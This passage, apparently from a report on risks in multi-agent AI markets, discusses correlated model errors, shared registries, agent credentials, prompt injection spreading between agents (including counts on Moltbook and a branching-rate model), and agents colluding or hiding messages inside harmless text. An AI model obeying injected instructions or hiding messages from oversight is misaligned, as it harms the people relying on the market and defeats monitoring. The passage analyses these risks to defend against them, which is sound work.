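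Using different models helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of one program, many of which shared the same failures.

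Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents does not solve this. They studied AI traders and separated each order into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they largely cancel out in a big market. If the average correlation between them is *ρ*, the variance of the average remainder is

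(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

where *σ*² is the variance for one trader and *N* is the number of traders. The first term shrinks as traders join, and the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated *σ*² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With 100 traders, the variance would be about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if they were independent.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than the statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs that Ross and colleagues compared came from only seven models.

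Similar behaviour is harmless, or even useful, when the agents' information is right. In simulated markets, prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave every trader commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Only 42–68% of orders, depending on the model, pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral. The commentary also told the traders to act on the lower figure, so the experiment resembles a prompt injection as much as a false rumour. Newer models may resist it better.

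Hedden and Raghavan (2026) are less worried about everyone using one algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, they consider decisions such as hiring and lending, and doubt that a single algorithm makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere. But trading is different because each trader's order moves the price that all the others see, while a lender's decision about one applicant does not change the next applicant's finances.

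Greater ability does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Shared mechanisms that slow or stop agents are more promising, such as a mandatory delay between a decision and the trade, or an automatic halt when too many agents do the same thing at once.

### The dangers that shared systems add

Shared infrastructure creates a common point of failure. A registry that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. During those hours, every agent that depends on it must either stop trading, so that one fault halts them all, or trade without checks, which gives attackers a reason to knock the registry out. If a failure spreads across several registries and marketplaces, no single operator can halt it. Reid and colleagues add that an operator who tried might have no legal protection for the interruption.

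An agent card is only a self-description, so a dishonest agent can copy a reputable agent's card. Wibowo and Polyzos favour credentials signed by recognised bodies. An agent offering financial advice, for example, would have to show one from a financial authority. Buyers would have to trust the issuer, but no widely trusted issuer exists for agents. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites automatically, as the nearest model. Credentials are also difficult to withdraw. Issuers can make them expire quickly, but an agent that runs for months must then keep renewing them.

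A shared channel can also spread an attack. A false V2V message can mislead a car, but it holds only a fixed set of measurements, so it cannot contain an instruction to forward it. Free text between agents can. A risk assessment that Reid and colleagues cite counted 506 prompt injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours, including 60 copies of the same post from one author. Shared workspaces carry a greater risk because, as Wibowo and Polyzos point out, one poisoned entry reaches every agent that reads the workspace.

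Whether such an attack grows depends on how many agents each hijacked agent reaches and what share of them obey. If each hijacked agent reaches 20 others and 10% obey, it hijacks two more, and the number of new victims doubles each round. Training that halves the share who obey, or a filter that blocks half the messages, would cut that from two to one, which keeps the number of new victims constant. Using both would cut it to 0.5, and the attack would die out.

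Collusion may also become easier, since a common price feed lets sellers monitor and respond to one another faster. Wibowo and Polyzos cite research in which agents hid messages inside harmless text, although the models of the time could not do so reliably. Strict message formats leave less room for hidden messages.

The last danger is surveillance. Encryption conceals what agents write but not when, how often or how much. If the café's agent contacts four sellers of coffee machines, a bank and an estate agent in one afternoon, anyone who can see the traffic may guess that the owner is opening a second café. An identity registry would hold an even more revealing record. The V2V certificate system split identifying information between organisations, but if a registry is to be used to find the person responsible for an agent, the link between them must be kept somewhere.

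### Will capable agents make protocols unnecessary?

The best evidence that general ability will let AI agents work together comes from Chirra and colleagues. They found that the newest models worked well with unfamiliar partners, including other companies' models, and did better as their general ability rose. Similarly, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers without needing vehicle-to-vehicle communication. If this continues, protocols that only translate between agents will matter less, because a capable agent can work out an unfamiliar format or ask about it.

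The same experiments also show that a shared text can matter more than differences in ability between models. In the card game Hanabi, all four models averaged at least 18.2 points with the bot that follows human conventions when they had those conventions in writing, and none averaged more than 14.9 without them.

The road evidence has a similar limit. Waymo's cars drove without V2V, but they relied on a lot of existing shared infrastructure, including traffic lights, a common traffic law, and the registration and insurance of other vehicles.

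Ability also improves on both sides of a deal. A better agent for the café may face a better agent for a dishonest wholesaler, and Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which the more capable agent got a significantly better deal. So the objection is strong for honest misunderstandings, but it fails where one side is hiding a fact that the other cannot discover.

### Can an agent be safe without protocols?

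Reid and colleagues describe a way for an agent to be safe without protocols, even though it can never be sure whom it is dealing with. They call it locking down the operating scope. A company gives its agent a narrow job, few tools and fixed procedures, and treats every stranger as a possible attacker. An insurer's agent, for example, might only copy details from customers' documents into a database. It needs no identifier from the sender, and if somebody hijacks it, it can't pay out money. Reid and colleagues consulted businesses in mid-2026 and found that most agents that dealt with outsiders were of this narrow kind.

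Vehicle engineers use the same principle. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the "operational design domain", the conditions a system is designed for. The system should detect when it is outside those conditions and switch to a safe fallback. Waymo's robotaxis, which serve only certain areas, follow this approach.

An agent locked down this tightly is less useful. For example, it could not choose a seller and commit £2,000 of the café's money. The approach also protects the company that runs the agent better than it protects everybody else. The insurer's agent may still copy down a forged invoice, and somebody will bear the loss.

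Even an agent with wider powers may not need a new protocol, because older systems already provide some of the same protections. A buyer who pays by card can dispute the charge, and a company register shows who owns the seller. The objection is therefore too strong for narrow agents, but it is about right for agents that make large commitments to strangers, provided that "protocols" includes these older payment systems and registers. For such agents, Al-Refai and colleagues' advice to assess both each agent's reliability and the trust between agents seems sound.

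### Which route can do what

| Risk | What agent-side competence can do | What shared infrastructure can do | What neither removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental clash | Most of the work: ask questions, rehearse, follow written conventions | Fix formats and decide who goes first when all options are equally good | Words that two companies read differently |
| Deception | Compare offers, demand evidence, walk away | Link sellers to verified owners, hold payments in escrow | Careless issuers and a seller's first large fraud |
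| Collusion | Very little, since owners profit and abler agents may collude more easily | Watch the whole market and impose penalties, though open channels can help colluders | Sellers that stay just inside the limits or leave the market |
| Spreading compromise | Ignore instructions hidden in what it reads, work with few permissions | Filter messages, close a channel, reverse transactions, though the same channels carry the attack | Harm that nobody can reverse |
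| Unaccountable harm | Keep records and ask the owner before risky steps | Lead back to a person or company that can be made to pay | Unregistered agents, and harm that many agents each cause a little of |
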